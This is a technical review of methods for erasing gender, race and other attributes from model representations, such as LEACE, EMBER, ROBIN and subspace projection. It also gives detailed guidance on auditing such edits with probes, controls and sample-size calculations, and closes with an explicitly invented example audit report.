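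Karvonen and Marks didn't train probes to check whether race or gender was still readable after the edit. Since the group averages can still differ, even a linear probe might succeed. The goal in screening is small gaps in decisions, but achieving them wouldn't justify sharing the hidden states as anonymous data. The study covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women. Its prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and it had no measure of which candidates deserved an interview. The edit requires access to hidden states, so the researchers could not apply it to the commercial models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

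### Token embeddings and the output matrix

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, edited token embeddings to make models forget topics such as Harry Potter. Their method, EMBER, approximates each embedding as a sum of features that small groups of tokens share:

e = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + remainder

The method finds the features that belong mostly to tokens about the topic and subtracts their contributions, multiplied by a strength δ. This is not a projection, because the amount subtracted depends on the fitted coefficients y rather than the embedding's component along z, and δ is often greater than 1. The edit also changes at most 174 of the tokens in the vocabulary.

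The results show that a model can draw heavily on its token embeddings. With EMBER alone, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased topics fell from 84.4% to 45.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Combining EMBER with methods that edit the MLPs made the knowledge harder to restore. After retraining on a few paragraphs about the topic, Llama reached 70% accuracy if the topic had been erased with RMU, one of those methods, but 47% if it had been erased with both RMU and EMBER. These experiments did not test social bias, which involves many more words than a topic like Harry Potter.

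Suslik and colleagues left the output matrix unchanged because even small changes to it severely damaged the generated text. In some models, including Gemma-2, the input embeddings and output matrix are tied, meaning they normally share the same numbers. Editing only the input embeddings then leaves an intact copy in the output matrix, which someone could use to restore the original embeddings.

A little algebra shows why projecting the output matrix is also risky for gender. The score of a token with output row e is h · e, where h is the final vector. If P is an orthogonal projection, then

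h · (Pe) = (Ph) · e

so projecting every row has the same effect on the scores as projecting the final vector. If P deletes the difference between the rows for "she" and "he", the two words always get equal scores, apart from any constant bias terms. This would be appropriate after "The nurse said that", but not after "My mother said that". An engineer who projects tied embeddings makes this change too, perhaps without intending to.

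### Removing directions from attention heads

An attention layer contains several heads, each of which gathers different information from other tokens. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) introduced ROBIN, which edits only the heads that seem most involved in gender bias. Using WinoBias sentences and copies with the pronouns swapped, ROBIN ranks heads by how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes in their attention weights. For each of the top 20 heads, it computes the differences between the head's outputs for up to 400 pairs of sentences, finds the four main directions of these differences without centring them, and removes those directions with a true orthogonal projection.

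The gap in the next table is the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities a model gives to the original and swapped pronouns. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and can't be compared between BERT and GPT-2.

| Model and edit | Gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 45.97 | 12.11 |
| BERT, 20 heads set to zero | 20.73 | 13.43 |
| BERT, four directions removed per head | 19.14 | 11.98 |
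| GPT-2, none | 15.34 | 71.35 |
| GPT-2, 20 heads set to zero | 10.50 | 96.31 |
| GPT-2, four directions removed per head | 9.78 | 75.59 |

Removing a few directions did much less damage than switching off whole heads. The two edits used slightly different rankings of the heads, but the top 20 overlapped heavily, so the type of edit probably explains most of the difference in damage.

The fairness result is less convincing. Jahan used the same sentences to choose the heads, estimate the directions and measure the gap, and acknowledges that this favours the method. The gap also doesn't measure stereotyping. A model that gives "he" 70% and "she" 30% in every sentence has a gap of 40 even if occupations have no effect on its predictions. On StereoSet, which tests whether a model rates stereotyped sentences as more likely, the edit slightly worsened both models' scores (from 54.8% to 55.8% for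 BERT and from 60.2% to 61.7% for GPT-2, where 50% is neutral).

Choosing heads is difficult because several can carry the same information. In the astronomy model, switching off the head whose output best revealed a galaxy's spread had almost no effect on predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that the other eleven heads in the layer together revealed the spread just as well as that head alone. Ranking heads by probe results would have led to the wrong target, which supports Jahan's decision to rank them by their effect on the model's loss.

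### Projection in a shared space for several languages

A direction estimated from English sentences may not work in German, because a model can place a sentence and its translation far apart. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, tried to solve this with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses vectors and rebuilds them. They trained it on translated TED talks so that matching sentences in English, French, German and Dutch would get similar 128-dimensional vectors. They then applied INLP or SentDebias to these compressed vectors.

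The projection is linear in the compressed space. But the encoder and decoder are nonlinear, so the full edit is not a projection of the model's hidden states, and LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover it.

The bias score below measures how far Aya-expanse-8B's rate of choosing the stereotyped sentence is from 50%, averaged over gender, race and religion. All the directions come from English text.

| Test language | No edit | INLP on hidden states | INLP in shared space | SentDebias in shared space |
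|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| French | 16.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| German | 11.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 7.8 |

The shared space did better in every language, while ordinary INLP made German and Dutch slightly worse. But each sample had only 40 pairs of sentences, so changing one answer moves a sample's score by 2.5 points. A model choosing at random would typically score about 6 points away from 50% on a sample of that size. A low score could also mean that compression had damaged the model's ability to process the sentences, since random choices look unbiased on this test. Running the autoencoder without the projection would be a useful control.

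### Image-text models

Image-text models such as CLIP represent pictures and captions in the same space, so a photograph of a nurse lies close to the words "a photo of a nurse". An engineer can apply a projection to the final vectors of both. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with an earlier method that sets the 100 coordinates most useful for predicting an attribute to neutral values. Replacing 100 of CLIP's 512 coordinates in this way lowered a linear probe's accuracy on gender only from 94.7% to 94.0%. The coordinates for different attributes also overlapped, with 37 of the 100 gender coordinates also selected for race.

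Their alternative, Subspace Projection Debiasing, deletes directions found by INLP and then adds the same vector to every embedding. This vector is the deleted part of the average embedding for images that a classifier found hard to label. The method is therefore an orthogonal projection plus a constant, like the midpoint shift for a single attribute. The table shows how accurately linear probes predicted each attribute from images of faces:

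| Directions removed | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 1 for gender | 92.9% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| 5 for gender | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| 10 for gender | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| 10 for race | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| 10 for age | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |

Removing age made gender even harder to predict than removing gender did. The edit therefore deleted far more than age, possibly including information that an application needs.

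Because removing one direction had only a weak effect, Zhao and colleagues conclude that bias is spread over a subspace. This is plausible for race and age, since equalising the averages of seven racial groups can take six directions. For gender, the weak effect may have more to do with INLP than with how bias is distributed. The earlier comparisons on word vectors and biographies showed that INLP can need many directions where projecting out the difference between two group averages needs only one.

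The size of the edit's effect varied across applications. When CLIP matched photographs to occupations, how often it chose each occupation differed between groups by an average of 11.6 points before the edit and 9.9 points after, while accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.3%. The coordinate method reduced the gap to 10.2 points, which differs from the edit's result by less than the reported uncertainty. In an image search with gender-neutral captions, the measure of imbalance fell from 0.172 to 0.070.

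Image generation improved less. Stable Diffusion XL generated ten pictures for each of 83 occupations from prompts that didn't specify gender. The more common gender in each occupation made up an average of 83.3% of its pictures before the edit and 78.7% afterwards. Choosing each person's gender by a coin toss would give about 62%. The researchers tested the edited vectors only with linear probes, so nonlinear probes may recover much more gender information.

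### When reducing one bias worsens another

A model's preference for a stereotyped sentence is the sum of contributions from many directions, some of which cancel each other out. Suppose a direction related to religion adds 0.4 to the preference for a religious stereotype and the gender direction subtracts 0.3, leaving a preference of 0.1. Deleting the gender direction raises the preference to 0.4, even though the religion direction is unchanged.

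Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for such side effects in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used four methods to target gender, race, religion or profession bias, and measured all four biases each time. Two of the methods, "logit steering" and "activation patching", are orthogonal projections despite their names. Logit steering removes a direction from the hidden states at the second-to-last layer, and activation patching removes it at the last five layers. The other two methods change the prompt or the model's weights.

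The researchers scored the models on StereoSet with a measure that combines bias and coherence:

score = coherence × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

Here, s is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype, and coherence is the percentage in which it prefers a relevant sentence to an unrelated one. Across all four methods, the score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of experiments. Scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of tests. A score can fall because the model has become less coherent, even if it is no more biased.

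The projections often failed to reduce even the bias they targeted. They lowered the preference for stereotypes in 35% of runs when applied at one layer and 42.5% when applied at five, while an edit with random effects would lower it about half the time. This is probably because Chand and colleagues estimated each direction from the final layer but removed it from earlier ones, where the same direction may represent something else. Karvonen and Marks estimated a separate direction for every layer, so these failures are only weak evidence against their method.

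The reliability of the evidence for side effects also depends on the size of the test sets. Religion showed some of the largest changes, but it had only 78 examples, so changing one answer moves the stereotype percentage by 1.3 points. The evidence for profession is better because it had 827 examples. Targeting race lowered the combined score for profession by an average of 3.2 points, which was statistically significant, but the researchers compared 16 combinations of targeted and measured bias and would expect about one such result by chance.

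## Running and reporting an audit

An audit should test the exact claim made about an edit. "Nobody can read gender from these vectors" needs different evidence from "this classifier recognises female and male nurses equally well", and an edit can pass one test and fail the other. When an audit is falsely reassuring, the cause is usually simple, such as testing a probe on the data used to fit the eraser, using too few test cases, or relying on a single weak probe.

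### The order of tests

Before editing anything, the auditor should write down the claim, the groups, the probes and the largest result that would still count as a pass. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* is a good model. It explored ideas on 20% of the people in the face dataset, fixed its analysis plan, and only then ran the main experiment on the other 80%.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a pass cannot show |
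|---|---|---|
| 1. Targeted measure, such as direct bias | The code removed the intended direction | That other directions carry no bias |
| 2. New linear probe on new cases | This probe recovers little of the attribute | That nonlinear probes, or probes given the task label, would also fail |
| 3. Several nonlinear probes | These probes, with this much training data, recover little | That no other probe could do better |
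| 4. Probes within each task label | The vectors add little to what the label reveals, for these probes | That the label itself reveals nothing |
| 5. The application | Groups get similar results in this application | That other applications are fair, or that this one will be after retraining |
| 6. General quality | The edit preserved the abilities tested | That it preserved everything else |

The tests that take the least work come first. Failing the first test usually means there is a bug, which should be fixed before continuing. Later failures matter only if they contradict the claim. If a neural network can predict gender from the vectors, that may not worry a team that uses them in a single classifier with fair errors, but it should worry a team that publishes them. The fifth test is still necessary after the vectors pass the probe tests because, as Simai and colleagues warn, erasure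 doesn't guarantee fairness.

For the sixth test, *MANCE* trains probes for attributes that the edit should preserve, such as profession when gender is the target, and compares erasers that lose no more than a fixed number of points on those probes. Its results also show why every average should be reported with the number of cases it covers. With a limit of one point, one table gives Obliviator's average leakage as 0.0 points, but that average covers only 13 of 39 combinations of model and attribute. Another table covers all 39 and gives 4.3 points.

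### Why the fitting data prove nothing

Suppose an auditor trains a logistic probe on the four example words after LEACE. The probe starts with zero weights, so it gives every word a 50% chance of being female. The gradient for these weights is half the sum of the male vectors minus half the sum of the female vectors. Both sums are (0, 0, 1.12), so the gradient is zero and the weights stay at zero. However, the product of two coordinates still separates the groups perfectly.

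LEACE makes the average embeddings equal across labels on the fitting data, even if the labels are random, so a probe that scores at chance on that data is no evidence about leakage. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, linear probes scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data for all 85 pairs of face attributes and all four image models. On photographs of new people, neural networks without the task label averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

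On new data, even a linear probe may score slightly above chance, because the eraser only estimates the group averages. The same paper gives a rough upper limit for this effect:

AUROC ≈ Φ( √[ (d − 1) / (2n p(1 − p)) ] )

Here d is the number of dimensions, n is the number of cases used to fit the eraser, and p is one group's share of them. With 768 dimensions and 20,000 cases split equally, the limit is 0.61. A real probe will usually score lower, because it has to find the leftover direction from its own data. A score of 0.53 here doesn't necessarily mean the code is wrong, but it is a reason to fit the eraser on more data.

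### Holding out words and people

Auditors need to train every probe on the edited embeddings, as an attacker would. A probe trained before the edit may fail simply because the vectors have moved.

The test words must also be absent from the probe's training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) randomly assigned each word one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A linear probe then predicted the tags in other sentences with 71.2% accuracy, mostly by recognising words from its training data. If "nurse" appears in both the training and test sentences, a probe can likewise memorise its label without detecting anything that "nurse" shares with other female-leaning words. With biographies or photographs, all the material from one person should be in either the training set or the test set.

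*Erasing the Wrong Thing* divided people into five groups and tested on each group in turn. Each time, it used 80% of the remaining people to fit the eraser and 20% to train the attackers, setting aside a tenth of each part for choosing settings. The attackers were therefore never trained on the data used to fit the eraser.

Such a scheme can leave too few examples of rare combinations. In the chest radiographs, the data for choosing between attackers had only one to nine images per fold that showed a tube without a collapsed lung. The researchers couldn't choose attackers by their success within each diagnosis, so they chose by overall success, which sometimes favoured the weaker attacker. For two of the three image models, this lowered the measured leakage from 0.723 to 0.671 and from 0.731 to 0.648. An auditor in this position should report each attacker's results separately.

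Choosing between versions of the edit also requires data separate from the test cases. An iterative eraser produces a series of edits, and *MANCE* reports the one with the least leakage within the damage limit, apparently using the test cases to choose. Because the scores are noisy, the lowest one tends to underestimate that edit's leakage.

### Baselines

If the groups are unequal in size, chance accuracy is the share of the larger group. In the biographies from earlier sections, always guessing "male" is right 53.7% of the time, so a probe with 54% accuracy barely beats guessing. But accuracy can stay at this level even if the probe reliably gives women higher scores than men. AUROC detects this, and its chance level is 0.5 regardless of group sizes. Scores well below chance are also a warning, since an attacker could reverse the probe's answers.

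Deleting any direction changes the vectors, so every table of results needs a control with the same number of random directions deleted. In its language-model experiments, *LEACE* drew new random directions for each batch of text and averaged the results, which keeps one unusual draw from distorting the comparison. Auditors should also report how much of the vectors' variance each edit removes. A random direction in 768 dimensions holds 1/768 of the variance on average, but the attribute's direction may hold far more.

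To find how high a probe can score by chance, the auditor shuffles the attribute labels in the probe's training data within each task label, retrains the probe, and tests it on the real labels. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* repeated this many times and used the 97.5th percentile of the scores as its threshold for leakage. The threshold was an AUROC of 0.523 for the faces and 0.578 for the radiographs, where one combination of labels was rare.

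### How many test cases

If a probe guesses at random on n balanced cases, 95% of its results will fall within

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

of 50%. With 400 cases, that is plus or minus 4.9 points. Solving for a margin of 2 points gives n = 2,401, so cutting the margin by a little more than half takes six times as many cases.

The margin of error matters most when a probe appears to fail. A score of 50% on 400 cases is also compatible with a true accuracy of nearly 55%, so an edit should pass only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the limit. It isn't enough that the score doesn't differ significantly from chance. *MANCE* uses 2,400 test cases for its language models, which gives a margin of about 2 points with balanced groups. But it counts an edit as "at chance" if accuracy is within 0.5 points of the larger group's share, and a test of that size is too small to reliably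 detect such a small difference.

These formulas assume independent cases. If 400 texts come from 100 people, and the probe is either right about all of a person's texts or wrong about all of them, the margin is 9.8 points, the same as for 100 independent texts. Calculating the interval by resampling people rather than individual texts accounts for this.

Testing many probes raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of ten independent probes has a 2.5% chance of exceeding the limit by luck, the chance that at least one does is 22%. An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing the strongest probe on validation data and testing only that one. Reporting the highest test score is also defensible, because it errs on the side of caution.

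### Probe capacity and control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's random tags are an example of a control task. They wanted to know whether a probe finds information in the vectors or just memorises labels, so they subtracted its accuracy on random tags from its accuracy on real ones. They called the difference selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
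| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was much better at memorising. Fewer hidden units, less training data and a penalty on large weights each made networks more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably do so.

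*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes control tasks as a baseline for probes, but two earlier papers criticize them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve them by storing each training word's tag and guessing the most common tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe had the lowest selectivity, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. It questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone and not from the vectors.

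I think selectivity is the wrong goal for an audit of erasure. An attacker can use a large network, so restricting the probe to make it more selective could hide leakage. Memorising training examples also doesn't help a probe with words or people outside its training data.

The greater danger is a probe that is too weak. The probe should at least recover the attribute easily from the unedited vectors. Akbari and colleagues also suggest checking whether a flexible probe can fit its own training data, because failure there is stronger evidence of erasure than failure on new data. In their test, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell nearly to chance. This is persuasive only if the same network can fit shuffled labels on the unedited vectors. Otherwise, the network may be too small or badly trained.

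### WEAT as an audit measure

WEAT's result depends heavily on the words chosen. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "door" with "curtain" in word2vec vectors. "Door" was the more male of the two when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but the more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had the largest possible effect size, 2, and a p-value of 0.

These numbers are extreme because each side has only one target word. If the two words score s₁ and s₂, their standard deviation is |s₁ − s₂| / 2, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. Two words can be split in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. Counting the observed split as well would raise the 0 to 0.5. The example therefore exaggerates how easy it would be to produce a significant result with longer lists, but the reversal is real. An auditor who tries enough lists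 can probably find one that gives a favorable result, so auditors should choose the lists before the edit, publish them and report the range of results across alternatives.

Word frequency is another problem, because frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose a word of length 1 has a dot product of 1.2 with both "he" and "she", so it has no component along she − he. If "he" has length 3 and "she" has length 2, the cosines are 0.4 and 0.6, and WEAT measures a female lean. For a single pair, rescaling all the vectors to length 1 before estimating and removing the direction avoids this.

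Ethayarajh and colleagues propose replacing WEAT with the relational inner product association (RIPA), the dot product of a word's vector with the first principal component of the pair differences. RIPA is useful for describing unedited vectors, but like direct bias, it is zero by construction once an edit deletes that component.

Averaging WEAT scores can also mislead. In *FairLangProc*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks and measured how strongly it associated men with mathematics and women with the arts. Without debiasing, the effect size ranged from 0.005 to 0.704 depending on the task. A method that makes the model spread its attention over more words lowered the average from 0.244 to 0.049. But one of its nine scores was −0.762, a strong association in the opposite direction, which cancelled out several positive scores. The average absolute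 score was 0.247, so the associations were no weaker on average than before. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call for repeated runs with different random seeds before drawing firm conclusions.

### Software

FairLangProc, the Python package their paper introduces, combines many of these tools. It includes WEAT, SentDebias, measures based on word probabilities and generated text, and a loader for 13 bias datasets, including WinoBias and StereoSet, which users download separately. The paper describes no probes for recovering an erased attribute, so the package doesn't replace the second, third and fourth tests. Its SentDebias example also fine-tunes the model after adding the projection. Anyone who copies that example should run the probes on the final model, because fine-tuning can encode gender in other directions.

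The concept-erasure library, released with *LEACE*, fits the eraser. Scikit-learn has linear probes, SVMs and small neural networks, and its GroupKFold keeps each person's data on one side of a split. The shuffled-label and random-direction controls take only a few lines of code.

### A one-page report

The following report is invented, including every number. A job site represents candidates' profiles as vectors, which a classifier uses to sort the candidates into nurses and physicians. The site wants to remove gender from the vectors and would also like to share them with a partner.

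| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claims | The classifier recognises women and men about equally well; the partner can't read gender from the vectors |
| Vectors | 768 dimensions, from a frozen language model |
| Attribute | Self-reported gender, women and men only |
| Edit | LEACE, one direction, with the classifier retrained afterwards |
| Data | 20,000 people to fit the eraser and classifier, 6,000 to train and choose probes, 2,400 to test; one profile each |
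| Test groups | 840 female and 480 male nurses; 360 female and 720 male physicians |
| Controls | 20 random directions, deleted one at a time; 200 probes trained on shuffled labels |

The 95% intervals are in brackets. The job site set the limits before the edit, and a result passes only if its whole interval is within the limit.

| Invented result | No edit | Random direction | LEACE | Limit | Verdict |
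|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest component along the erased direction | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | Pass; code check only |
| Gender, linear probe | 92.0% | 92.0% | 51.5% (49.5 to 53.5) | 55% | Pass |
| Gender, best nonlinear probe | 93.1% | 93.0% | 88.0% (86.7 to 89.3) | 55% | Fail |
| Gender within each profession, AUROC (shuffled labels: 0.53) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 (0.93 to 0.95) | 0.55 | Fail |
| Nurses recognised, women minus men | 9 points | 9 points | 3 points (−0.6 to 6.6) | 5 points | Unclear |
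| Physicians recognised, men minus women | 9 points | 9 points | 3 points (−1.3 to 7.3) | 5 points | Unclear |
| Loss of profession accuracy | – | 0 points | 0.5 points (−0.3 to 1.3) | 2 points | Pass |

In this invented example, the auditors decide not to share the vectors, because a neural network can still predict gender from them. They also decide not to launch the classifier yet. Its gaps are smaller than before, but the test is too small to show that they are below 5 points. If the gaps stay at 3 points, about 11,100 test profiles with the same mix of groups would be enough to show this. The auditors will repeat the audit whenever the language model or the classifier changes.
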